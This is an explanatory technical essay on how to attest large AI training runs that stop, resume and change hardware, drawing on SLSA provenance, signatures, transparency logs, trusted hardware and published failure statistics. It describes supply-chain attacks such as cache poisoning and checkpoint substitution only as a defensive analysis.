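# Attesting a training run that stops, restarts and changes hardware

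## What is an attested build, and what does a training run save when it stops?

A build is the process that turns source code into a program people can run. An attested build also produces a signed statement of what went in, what process ran and what came out, so that someone who was not there can check the program before using it. Training a large AI model resembles a build in that it turns code, data and settings into a very large set of numbers. But most software builds finish in minutes or hours without interruption, while a large training run takes weeks or months, during which it crashes, resumes from saved copies, and loses and gains machines. Any point where this happens is a break, and the training between two successive breaks is a segment. Whether one signed statement can cover a run with many breaks, or every segment needs its own, depends on what a signature can establish for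 a simple build and on what a training job saves to disk when it stops.

### A small program and its paperwork

Suppose a developer writes a small tool for resizing photographs. A hosted build service compiles the source code into a two-megabyte file, which users download.

The easiest protection is a digest, a short value that a hash function computes from the file's bytes. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is two megabytes or two terabytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a quite different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard* states that digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since they were computed. The check shows only whether the file matches the digest, so a user who copies both from the same web page learns little, because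 an intruder who can replace one can replace the other.

A digital signature helps guard against that intruder. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, Chen, Moody and colleagues write that signatures are used to detect unauthorized changes and authenticate the signer. They add that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, since the signer cannot easily disown it. Signing a statement does not make it true. If the developer signs the words "this file contains no malicious code", a valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed those words, but the file may still contain malicious code.

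Provenance is a record of how an artifact was made. It connects a downloaded file to particular source code, which neither a digest nor a bare signature does. The record states which version of the source was compiled, by which service and with which settings, and gives the digest of the resulting file. A user can then reject a correctly signed file that came from the wrong repository. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) briefly describes the layers of the usual format. The in-toto framework defines the structure of a statement: one or more subjects (the artifacts), a predicate type (what kind of claims follow) and a predicate (the claims themselves). DSSE, an envelope format, wraps the signed payload. Sigstore, a signing service, binds short-lived keys to people's existing identities. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that defines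 what a build's provenance record should contain and how far a reader may rely on it.

How far a build record can be trusted depends on who writes it and where. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero. Level 1 requires only that a record exist. The record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, but it catches mistakes such as building from the wrong commit. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which prevents tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform to prevent tampering during the build as well.

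On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, with cryptographically valid attestations. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they opened a code contribution that ran inside the project's own automated workflow and used it to plant malicious files in a shared cache, which one job fills and a later job restores. When the project's release job restored the cache, the malicious code searched the job's memory, found the token that identified the job to Sigstore, and used it to publish 84 malicious package artifacts across 42 packages. The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and builder. By SLSA's account, the platform reached only Level 2, not the Level 3 that several press reports claimed, and Level 3's rules on isolating builds from one another would have blocked the cache poisoning.

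TanStack was vulnerable because a job loaded state left by an earlier job without checking it. A training run does the same whenever it resumes, unless someone has added a check.

A signed record can also go into a transparency log, a public list to which its operator can add entries but from which nobody can remove or alter one unnoticed. Sigstore runs such a log, called Rekor. Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, in which digests of entries are hashed together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, up to a single root digest that depends on every entry. Changing an old entry changes the root, and independent witnesses who kept earlier roots can spot the mismatch. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), an internet standard for logs of this sort, uses "receipt" for the signed proof that a statement is in the log, and "equivocation" for a log giving inconsistent proofs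 to different readers. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that being in the log does not make an entry trustworthy. A thief with a stolen identity can get a malicious statement logged, and the log helps only if the identity's owner watches for entries they did not make. *RFC 9943* similarly notes that a log cannot prevent signers from being dishonest but makes it possible to hold them accountable. For a training run, a log means that nobody can replace a record from the third week with a more favorable one in the tenth without the change being detectable.

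### The same record for a training job

SLSA's provenance format has few fields, and most of them carry over to training without much strain. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Photograph tool | Training job |
|---|---|---|
| Build type | Standard compile workflow, with a link to its documentation | Pretraining with a named launch program, with a link to its documentation |
| External parameters | Repository address and branch | Code repository, configuration file, dataset name, number of steps |
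| Resolved dependencies | Exact source commit, compiler, libraries | Exact code commit, software image, every data file and the tokenizer, each with its digest |
| Builder identity | The hosted build service | The cluster and its job scheduler, with everyone able to alter them |
| Invocation ID | Job 48213 | The scheduler's job number |
| Start and finish times | 14:02 and 14:05, same day | 3 March and 19 May |
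| Subject (output digests) | Digest of the compiled file | Digests of the released weight files |

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a short position paper, proposes a fuller list of what to record about training. Besides data, code and software environment, the list includes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, the type of accelerator chip and its driver versions, and a checksum of the training logs. In SLSA, settings under the developer's control belong among the external parameters, or in a configuration file whose digest the record includes. Settings that the platform chooses go under internal parameters, and logs go under byproducts, two optional fields that the table leaves out. The paper proposes recording the hyperparameters and seeds only as hashes, presumably so that a developer can keep them private and still be held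 to them later. But a hash of a seed alone hides very little, because seeds are often small numbers and anyone can hash the likely ones and compare.

Some fields deserve more trust than others. SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted. The record must include them, and whoever uses the artifact must check them against what they expected. The builder is the party that readers trust to run the job faithfully and fill in the record correctly, and SLSA counts the hardware and the people involved as part of it. With the photograph tool, the builder is an outside service with no stake in the result. A laboratory that trains a model on its own cluster is both developer and builder, so it is vouching for itself.

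The dependency list may also be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort to make it complete, even at Level 3. A library missing from a photograph tool's record is a nuisance to whoever investigates the next security bug. The gap could matter more in a training record, where the missing item might be the dataset that someone most wanted to know about.

With ordinary software, sceptics can get round some of this by compiling the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, a tampered-with original will not match their clean copy. But repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original run, and small numerical differences between machines may keep even an honest rerun from matching bit for bit.

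The SLSA format has one invocation ID, one start time and one finish time. A scheduler may well issue a new job number at each restart, and the standard fields don't distinguish eleven weeks of continuous training from eleven weeks with forty crashes and a return to an earlier checkpoint. The byproducts field is the closest fit for intermediate states, but SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file there. It makes an exception for files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce, and checkpoints fit that description.

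### What the run has to save

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, often tens or hundreds of billions of them. Training changes them in small steps. In each step the program draws a batch of examples from the data, runs the model on them, and computes a loss, a single number for how badly the model did. It then computes the gradient *g*, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer turns the gradient into an update. For Adam, a widely used optimizer, the rule for each weight *w* is:

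- m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
- v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
- w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here *m* is a running average of recent gradients and *v* a running average of their squares. The hats mark a correction that depends on the step count *t* (m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ), and likewise for v). The learning rate η sets the step size and follows a schedule that also depends on *t*. The other symbols are constants.

These lines show everything a run must save to continue. It needs the weights, the optimizer state (*m* and *v*), the step count and the schedule. It also needs its position in the data, because the gradient depends on which examples come next, and the state of the random-number generator if the program shuffles data or randomly switches off parts of the network. Together these are the training state. A job that restores the weights but resets *m* and *v* to zero will take different steps than it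 would have taken without stopping. If it loses its place in the data, it may read some examples twice and never read others.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state. It is an input to all later training, much as source code is an input to a build. Developers normally release only the weights, so the output digests in a finished provenance record do not cover the optimizer state, data position or random-number state that shaped those weights.

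Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, and the job saves each weight, each *m* and each *v* as a four-byte number. The checkpoint then takes 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes. A release that rounds each weight to two bytes takes 140 gigabytes, a sixth as much, and because of the rounding, its digest will not match that of anything in the last checkpoint.

No single accelerator chip can hold and train such a model at a useful speed, so developers divide the work, usually in several ways at once. In data parallelism, groups of chips each run a copy of the model on different examples and then combine their gradients. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer, each holding a slice of its weights. In pipeline parallelism, successive groups of layers sit on different chips, and each group passes its results to the next.

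The example job uses eight chips to share each layer, four pipeline stages and 64 copies, so it occupies 8 × 4 × 64 = 2,048 chips. A common refinement of data parallelism also divides the optimizer state among the copies, so that each chip holds a piece that no other chip has. The quickest way to save is then for all the machines to write their chips' pieces at the same time. This produces some 2,048 pieces of about 410 megabytes each, plus an index of where each piece belongs.

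"The digest of the checkpoint" needs a definition before anyone can sign it. The natural choice is to hash every file, list the file names and digests with the step number in a manifest, and hash the manifest. For 2,048 files, the digests take up only about 130 kilobytes. But the files depend on how the job was divided when the checkpoint was saved, so the same training state saved from 1,024 chips would give different files and a different digest.

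### Trusted hardware

The machine that computes those digests may be under someone else's control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects running code and data from the machine's operator and can prove what software it started with. This proof is called remote attestation. In outline, the hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed message includes a fresh random number from the party requesting the proof, so that nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, names the roles: an Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the Evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the Attester.

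The word "attestation" thus has two meanings. Birkholz and colleagues quote two official definitions, one about signed hardware measurements and one about issuing a statement that requirements have been met, and advise writers to qualify the term. In the broad sense, which covers both definitions, an attestation is a signed statement that another party can check, whether it describes an artifact, a process or a machine.

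The two can work together. *Sentry* (2025) describes Atlas, a framework for attesting machine-learning pipelines that runs its attestation client inside a TEE such as Intel's SGX, to protect the client from tampering while it runs. This is useful, but it does not by itself protect the training that the client records. Remote attestation also does not cover everything the approved software later reads. If a TEE starts the right training program and that program loads a doctored checkpoint, the evidence about the program is still valid.

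A TEE's protected memory is also lost at shutdown, so anything the run needs after a break must be saved to ordinary storage, encrypted or not, and loaded again. The gap is the interval between the last trusted measurement of the state one segment saves and the first trusted measurement of the state the next segment loads.

### Three adversaries

Who might interfere, in the gap or elsewhere? It matters a good deal, because a defence against one adversary can be worthless against another.

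The storage attacker is an outsider, or someone using a compromised account, who can write to the storage that holds checkpoints and data but doesn't control the training machines or the signing key. The Codecov attack, on SLSA's list of past incidents, is a close parallel. The attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly.

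The untrusted operator, who runs the machines, could be a cloud provider or a disgruntled administrator. An operator can read ordinary memory, alter the training state before anyone hashes it, and choose when to stop or restart a machine. SLSA's model includes the possibility that an administrator can tamper with builds, but it still treats the platform, including its people, as trusted.

The lying developer wants the record to be wrong, perhaps because the run used data that the developer would rather not declare, or went on longer than reported. SLSA explicitly does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. One organization can hold two of these positions. For example, a laboratory with its own cluster is both developer and operator, and an outside inspector has to account for both roles.

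A self-signed record, which the developer signs with its own key, can stop only the storage attacker. For this to work, the key must be out of the attacker's reach, and the job must check the digests before it loads a checkpoint. Checking the signature only on release day leaves the run unprotected until then. Checking after loading can also be too late, because some model file formats allow code to run during loading, as Tan and colleagues warn. Such code could search memory for credentials, as the code in TanStack's release job did. The job must also know which checkpoint is the latest. Otherwise an attacker can put back an old checkpoint with its old signed statement (a stale-state attack) without forging anything, because both still pass every digest and signature check.

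The same record offers little protection against the untrusted operator. If the signing key is in ordinary memory on the operator's machines, the operator can copy it. If the developer keeps the key on its own machines, it signs digests that the operator's machines reported. TEEs are designed specifically to protect against this adversary.

A dishonest developer can simply sign a false statement. A self-signed record at most preserves that statement. Once it is in a transparency log, the developer can't quietly withdraw it or easily deny having made it, and anyone who later finds contrary evidence can hold the signed claim against the developer. That may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but the contrary evidence has to come from a source other than the developer's signature.

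## Why do training runs stop, and what is different when they start again?

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, is still the usual reference for how often a large run breaks. *MoFa* (2025) reports that the job ran on 16,384 GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator chip, and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. GPU failures made up 30.1% of the interruptions and faults in the chips' fast memory another 17.2%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

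One faulty chip can stop thousands of healthy ones because none can finish a step until all have contributed their gradients. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, gives this tight synchronization as the reason a single GPU failure or communication error can interrupt a whole job.

### How often a run breaks

If each server fails *r* times a day on average, and any failure stops the job, then a job on *N* servers will be interrupted about *N × r × T* times in *T* days. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, likewise states that the time between hardware failures is inversely proportional to the number of accelerators.

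Meta, ByteDance and Google have published later figures for their own jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers two long production jobs and a shorter one. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives Google's figures for models trained on TPUs, the company's own accelerator chips.

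| Job | Accelerators | Length | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | 419 unexpected |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 GPUs | — | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 GPUs | Three months | 175 incidents |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 GPUs | One month | 125 incidents |
| ByteDance, shorter job | 1,000 GPUs | 10 days | 28 separate runs |
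| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | — | Several hardware failures an hour |

At the usual eight GPUs per server, Meta's newer rate means about nine interruptions a day on 32,000 GPUs. Llama 3's rate, calculated the same way, was 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day, so Meta's machines seem to have become more reliable, if the two counts use the same definition of an interruption. The invented 2,048-chip job described earlier would occupy 256 servers for 77 days and be interrupted about 45 times at Meta's newer rate.

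I would put less weight on Salpekar and colleagues' figure of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. They call it an estimate in one passage and production data in another, and scaling their own rate for 32,000 GPUs up to 100,000 gives one failure every 50 minutes.

ByteDance's two long jobs ran on the same number of GPUs, but the mixture-of-experts model (which uses only some of its weights for each input) had about twice as many incidents per day as the dense one. Deliberate stops account for part of the difference, since engineers stopped the dense job to change code or data 20 times in three months and the mixture-of-experts job 31 times in one month. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts training needs more custom optimization, which leads to more restarts and more faulty code.

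### Sorting breaks by what they change

The mildest interruption is a crash after which the job restarts on the same machines. The processes are new, but the work is divided as before. This kind of restart suits temporary faults, such as a network link that drops and recovers. Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, retrying alone fixed 22.7% of failures.

In node replacement, the job keeps its size and layout but gets at least one different machine. Optical switches make this easy in Google's TPU systems. They connect blocks of 64 chips, so a spare block anywhere in the system can replace a failed one (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*).

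Preemption takes working machines away from a training job. *DynaTrain* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the common reasons: a more urgent job needs the machines, a cloud provider withdraws capacity it had rented out cheaply, or a service answering users' requests needs its chips back at peak hours. The training job may then wait, or resume on whatever chips are available, perhaps a different number or type.

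A job can also grow or shrink without stopping altogether, which engineers call elastic training. *End-to-End Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fault-tolerant and elastic training cut failed long-running jobs at Baidu by 34.49%. Elastic training changes how the training state is divided and may change the batch size. Recovery inside a running job is a related kind of break, in which the surviving machines keep their memory and a replacement copies what it needs from them.

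A rollback changes the history of the run, even if every machine stays the same. Engineers may roll back because the loss has spiked, and then skip the batches they suspect or adjust the settings. They may also roll back because of silent data corruption, in which a chip computes wrong values without reporting an error. In one case at Meta, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion jumped to more than ten million. ByteDance's engineers sometimes roll back a few steps after installing new code, to check that it reproduces the old losses bit for bit. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5% of all computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging.

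One event can belong to several of these types. ByteDance holds code changes that aren't urgent until the next failure, or until a time limit such as 24 hours, to avoid extra stops. An entry reading "crash, one machine replaced" could therefore leave out a new version of the training program. ByteDance stores every such change in a database, which a provenance record could draw on.

### One crash, from the fault to the first new step

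Suppose a GPU's memory fails during step 1,260 of a run that last saved a checkpoint after step 1,200. Meta and ByteDance have published enough detail to show what happens next.

The other chips keep waiting for a gradient that will never arrive. With the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used training library, they time out after about ten minutes. ByteDance shortens this wait with a monitoring program that checks the hardware every few seconds. It detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30.

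Next, the control software has to find the faulty hardware. Meta's tool works out which chips the others are waiting for, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers had caused on purpose. When a job hangs, ByteDance prefers speed to precision and may remove a whole pipeline group, even though usually only one or two of its machines are faulty. In a 9,600-GPU job that group is eight machines, so a single bad chip can change eight machines in the record.

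The job then needs replacements. Returning all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and asking for a new set can take up to five minutes, so operators keep a few machines ready. ByteDance sets the size of this reserve from past failure rates, which worked out to four machines for a job on 1,024.

Now every process has to reconnect to the others, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs at Meta and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Each process loads its piece of the checkpoint from step 1,200. The first step takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the program has to fetch its first batches of data and compile code for the chips.

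The job then repeats steps 1,201 to 1,259, which takes about another 20 minutes, before it reaches new work at step 1,260. Salpekar and colleagues put the restart alone at up to ten minutes on around 100,000 GPUs. If failures came every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart would leave only eight minutes, or 44% of the time, for training, without subtracting the time needed to repeat steps.

The first run through steps 1,201 to 1,259 used computing time and read data, but no later weights depend on it, provided that the job also restored its place in the data. In a record of the run, the segment's ending state is the checkpoint from step 1,200. It would be sensible to record the step where the job crashed too, since otherwise 20 minutes of computing on every chip goes unexplained.

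### Recovery without a checkpoint file

Saving more often reduces the work repeated after a restart. ByteDance's system saves the training state to the machines' ordinary memory after every step and keeps a second copy on another machine, so it no longer depends on remote storage for a quick restart. This slows training by less than 0.9%. Several newer systems avoid stopping the whole job.

Meta's system relies on the multiple copies of the model used in data parallelism, called replicas. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, there were 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. When one fails, the other 11 keep training while it restarts. To rejoin during step 100, for example, the returning replica copies the state at the end of step 99 from a healthy replica's memory. It contributes a gradient of zero to step 100 but receives the same combined gradient as the others, so it ends the step in the same state.

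In the test, training stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for roughly another 100 seconds when it returned. Salpekar and colleagues nevertheless use three minutes as the total, presumably because they had since found fixes for two causes of delay, though they had not yet rerun the test. From that total they project that 80% of the time would go to effective training, compared with 44% for full restarts.

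*ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) handles smaller losses. When replicas split the optimizer state between them, the only copy of a piece is lost if its machine fails. ElasWave therefore keeps a backup of each worker's piece in a neighbor's ordinary memory. After every step, the worker sends its gradients to the neighbor, whose processor applies the same update to the backup. When a machine fails, the remaining machines rebuild the full state from the pieces and backups they hold, then split it among themselves. They also take over the lost machine's examples. If three replicas were processing two examples each at a time, the remaining two now process three each, so the total is still six. If this overloads one stage of the pipeline, ElasWave moves whole layers to other stages.

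ElasWave repaired the connections in 0.15 to 0.37 seconds on 8 to 64 chips, compared with 12 to 16 seconds for rebuilding them all. These times don't include moving layers and optimizer state. The test system had 96 chips, so how ElasWave behaves on tens of thousands is an open question.

DynaTrain is for changes that the operator can plan. It treats each array of weights or optimizer values as one object and works out which region each chip holds before and after the change. A chip keeps the overlap between its old and new regions, sends what belongs only to the old one, and receives what belongs only to the new one. The data moves directly between GPUs. For example, if a matrix of 1,000 columns is split evenly across two chips and the new layout uses four, the first chip keeps columns 1 to 250 and sends columns 251 to 500 to another chip.

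With DynaTrain, Wang and colleagues measured less than 2 seconds for a model with 70 billion weights and 4.36 seconds for one with 235 billion. Saving and reloading the larger model through an ordinary checkpoint took about 24 minutes. Adding machines to a 32-GPU job interrupted training for 1.91 seconds and removing them for 3.05 seconds. Each change also needed about 40 seconds of background preparation. DynaTrain copies from the old chips, which must still be working, so these times do not apply to a crash.

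With all of these systems, a break may leave no checkpoint file to sign, which makes the build harder to attest. Meta's system writes a full checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, nearly two breaks would fall between checkpoints. The system does save every GPU's position in the data at each step, so a record could at least show exactly which examples the job had reached.

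The job could instead hash the state in memory at the break, but this could take longer than DynaTrain's switch unless several processor cores shared the work. The 840-gigabyte training state from the earlier example, spread over 128 GPUs, comes to 6.6 gigabytes each, and a core can hash perhaps 2 gigabytes a second with SHA-256. In ElasWave, the neighbor computes its backup instead of copying it, and an ordinary processor may not round exactly as the accelerator does, so the backup's digest may not match that of the piece it replaces.

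### What may differ afterwards

| Part of the run | How a break can change it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Replacement machines, or another type of chip | Different rounding, or wrong values from a faulty chip |
| Software | Code, library or driver updates installed during the stop | A change in the calculation itself |
| Batch size | A missing replica contributes no examples | A noisier gradient and fewer examples per step |
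| Learning rate | Engineers adjust it, or the schedule resumes at the wrong step | Larger or smaller updates |
| Data order | The job loses its place, engineers skip batches, or a replica reads its share late | Examples repeated, omitted or moved |
| Random state | The generator restarts, or work moves to a chip with a different generator | Different parts of the network switched off at random |
| Order of summation | More or fewer chips, or a new arrangement of them | Different rounding in the combined gradient |

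Some of these changes are attempts to compensate for others. When Meta's system loses one of 12 replicas, the batch shrinks to 11/12 of its size. Salpekar and colleagues recommend multiplying the learning rate by the square root of that fraction, a reduction of about 4%, to smooth out fluctuations in the loss. Their system also trains on every batch exactly once, so a replica that drops out resumes where it left off and reads its remaining examples later. The failure therefore changes the order of training, but a list of the data files would be the same.

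The last row of the table matters even when engineers restore everything else perfectly. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Gradients are sums over many chips. With 11 replicas instead of 12, the chips group the additions differently, which may change the last few bits of the result. The next step then starts from slightly different weights, and the difference can grow.

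### Exact resumption and its conditions

A matching digest can show that a job loaded exactly the state it had saved, but not that training then continues as it would have without the break. Resumption is bit-identical if every later weight has the same bits as in an uninterrupted run. This requires the complete training state, the same batches in the same order, and operations that always give the same output for the same input. In practice, it usually also requires the same type and number of chips in the same arrangement, with the same software.

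*Levanter* (2023), the release announcement for a training program from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, says that the same configuration is guaranteed to give bitwise identical results, even after preemption and resumption. The program's package page, *Scalable Training for Foundation Models with Named Tensors and JAX*, gives this guarantee for TPUs and warns that resuming on a different number of host machines "breaks reproducibility for now." The guarantee therefore covers a restart on an equivalent set of machines but not a change in their number. Levanter's *Hardware Agnostic Training* recommends keeping the batch size and number of steps the same when moving to other hardware, which avoids problems with the learning-rate schedule but does not guarantee bitwise identical results.

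*EasyScale* (2022) lets a job change its number of GPUs by keeping the number of logical workers fixed and having several share one GPU when there are fewer GPUs than workers. In the experiment, a job with four workers moved from four Nvidia V100 GPUs to two, and then to one V100 and two older P100s. With an option called D1, which stores additional state in the checkpoint, the losses were identical to those of an ordinary four-GPU run in the first two stages. They diverged in the third because the software automatically chose different low-level routines for the different GPUs. Adding a second option, D2, gave losses identical to those of a matching reference run in all three stages. The guarantee holds only if both runs train on the same number of small batches. Kang and colleagues classify EasyScale as elastic in data parallelism alone, so it does not cover a job that moves layers between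 pipeline stages.

Very large training jobs can be repeated exactly, at least over short stretches. Jouppi and colleagues list strict deterministic repeatability among the requirements for Google's training systems, because it helps with testing and finding faults. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. This method would be of little use unless healthy chips normally repeated a step exactly. ByteDance's rewinds are weaker evidence because they compare losses rather than whole training states, though several matching losses in a row make a hidden difference less likely.

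Determinism can make computation slower. Meta built a deterministic mode to find faulty machines. This mode turns off optimizations in the attention calculation and stops the software from automatically picking the fastest routine. Meta runs it on single servers as a diagnostic test.

When a resumed run is not bit-identical, engineers settle for statistical equivalence, meaning that the loss follows about the same curve and the finished model scores about as well. Salpekar and colleagues found no distinguishable lasting difference when they repeatedly removed replicas, but they used only 256 GPUs and models that use three billion weights at a time. They acknowledge that it is questionable whether the result holds at full scale. The evidence for ElasWave is even narrower, since Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights and shrank the job from eight chips to seven. The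 loss differed from that of an undisturbed run by an average of 0.2%, or 0.045% when each piece of work kept its original random state. They acknowledge that the changed order of addition may still introduce a small difference. DynaTrain's loss curve followed the baseline while the layout changed every 50 steps. This is good evidence that DynaTrain moved the state correctly, but a plotted curve is not proof that every bit agrees.

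These results are reassuring about quality, but they don't help anyone checking the model by digest. Someone who re-runs a segment of such a job would have to decide how large a numerical difference to accept.

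## When do many restarts still count as one build?

Whether a resumed job and its predecessor are one build or two depends on the definition of a build, and it affects what a verifier has to check. SLSA defines a build as running within a single build environment. When many machines share the work, the environment is the collection of all the machines that run the build's steps. The definition doesn't limit how long a build may last or require the collection to stay the same, so an eleven-week job that swaps machines could still count as one build. The rules on isolation make it harder to treat such a job that way.

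### What the isolation rules forbid

At Level 3, SLSA requires the platform to keep builds from affecting one another, even within the same project. Three of the rules matter for restarts:

- A build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build, so each build gets a fresh environment.
- Two builds that overlap in time must not be able to influence one another, for example by altering each other's memory.
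- A build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output must be identical with or without the cache.

A resumed training job exists to be influenced by its predecessor. Without that influence, it would start again from random weights.

SLSA's rules allow outside influence that was "specifically requested by the build itself". If a job starts on clean machines and requests a particular checkpoint, that checkpoint is an input, much like a library that a build downloads. The rule on fresh environments covers influences that the later build didn't request. In one example, a malicious build replaces a standard build tool on a machine, and the next build there uses the replacement without having requested it.

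Recovery inside a running job is harder to classify. In Meta's system, a returning replica copies the training state from a healthy replica's memory while the other machines keep working. If the interruption starts a new build, that build runs on machines whose memory is intact, so its environment is hardly fresh. If only the returning replica counts as a new build, two overlapping builds exchange gradients at every step.

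### A checkpoint as a cache entry

A build cache stores intermediate results so that later builds need not repeat the work. If a developer changes one of a program's 500 source files, the platform recompiles that file and takes the other 499 results from the cache. The platform should look up each result by a key that covers every input, including the compiler and its options. SLSA describes an attack on a cache whose key leaves out the options. The attacker compiles a login file with an option that makes the access check always succeed, and later builds pick up the result.

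Like a compiler's cache, a checkpoint saves a job from repeating finished work, but it affects the output far more. Deleting the cache adds a few minutes to a build and should give the same program, whereas deleting every checkpoint could add weeks to training and, unless training is bit-identical, would give a different model. Most large training jobs would therefore fail the requirement that a build produce the same output with or without its cache.

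The provenance format's dependency list seems a better place for checkpoints. Exchanges with a cache normally stay out of the record, but SLSA recommends listing them as dependencies if they influence the definition of the build, as a checkpoint seems to. But the dependency list may be incomplete, and the checkpoint is the one dependency it must not omit. A developer could name the checkpoint's digest in the launch command instead of asking for "latest". The digest would then be an external parameter, which the record must include.

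### Three tests of "one build"

A run is one build under the invocation test if one builder carried out one request. The argument is that someone who orders a model has no reason to care how often the platform had to retry. Google Cloud's provenance format, documented in *Build Type*, is a precedent, since its invocation ID identifies a whole pipeline run and the results of individual tasks are recorded as byproducts. A verifier could conclude that one named platform and the people behind it are answerable for the whole run, but little else, because SLSA lets each platform define what its invocation IDs mean. A laboratory could, for example, start forty unrelated jobs from one launch script and give them all the same ID.

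The recipe test requires one declared process from the first step to the last, with the same code, settings and rules for choosing data. This test is closest to how people already verify software. They compare the build type and external parameters with what they expected, and SLSA requires producers to build consistently enough for others to form those expectations. If a run passes, a verifier can assume the declared settings apply to every step. But they can't conclude that segment 12 began where segment 11 ended, because an attacker could swap in a checkpoint from another run and segment 12 would still follow the recipe.

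The succession test checks only the training state. Each segment must load exactly the state that an earlier segment saved, in a chain that goes back to the initial weights. The argument for this test is that training computes new weights from old ones, so this chain produces the released model. A verifier could conclude that nobody substituted another state at a break, but would learn nothing about the data or settings used between breaks.

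Succession alone is also too loose a test. If another company obtained the final checkpoint and continued training it two years later on its own data, the succession would be unbroken, but hardly anyone would call the result the same build. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, treats a retrained or fine-tuned model as a new artifact that needs its own signature.

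The recipe test can be applied to part of a run. For source code, SLSA tracks the "continuity" of each safeguard, such as mandatory review, from the first revision it protected. If someone switches the safeguard off, continuity starts again from a later revision. A training record could likewise list the current settings as applying since step 400,000 rather than for the whole run.

### Five hard cases

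The table assumes that the scheduler keeps one job number and that every segment loads a state with a matching digest.

| Event | One invocation | One recipe | Unbroken succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical machine replaces a failed one | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The platform upgrades a driver during a restart | Pass | Pass if the recipe allows other versions | Pass |
| The scheduler changes the batch size | Pass | Pass if the recipe has a rule for it | Pass |
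| A person changes the learning rate | Doubtful, since the request has changed | Fail | Pass |
| A rollback skips some data | Pass if automatic, otherwise doubtful | Pass if the recipe has a rule for it | Pass, without the abandoned steps |

A run can easily replace a machine and still count as one build, because a distributed build's environment already includes every machine that runs its steps. The new machine still needs checking. The working draft of SLSA's *Build Environment track* would require each environment to prove what software it had booted, and the platform to tie that proof to a build ID before dispatching any work. A machine that joins in week five could perhaps be tied to the ID from week one. But if it comes from a less secure part of the platform, SLSA requires a different builder identity, and the run no longer has a single builder.

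A driver upgrade leaves the checkpoint unchanged but may change the rounding in every later step. If the platform controls the driver, the driver version is an internal parameter, which the record may omit and verifiers need not check. If the driver is part of the developer's software image, it is a dependency. A record of the whole job could list both versions, but SLSA's dependency list is unordered, so readers couldn't tell which version ran at which steps.

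SLSA sorts parameters by who sets them, regardless of how much they affect the result. A batch size in the developer's configuration file is external, and verifiers must check it. If the scheduler reduces it because one of 12 replicas has failed, the new value is arguably internal, and the platform may leave it out. Sorting parameters this way makes sense for ordinary software, where giving a compiler fewer processor cores shouldn't change the program. SLSA gives a job's priority as an example of something to leave out, provided that careful analysis finds no security impact. But on a shared training cluster, a low priority can cause the scheduler to shrink the job, which changes the weights.

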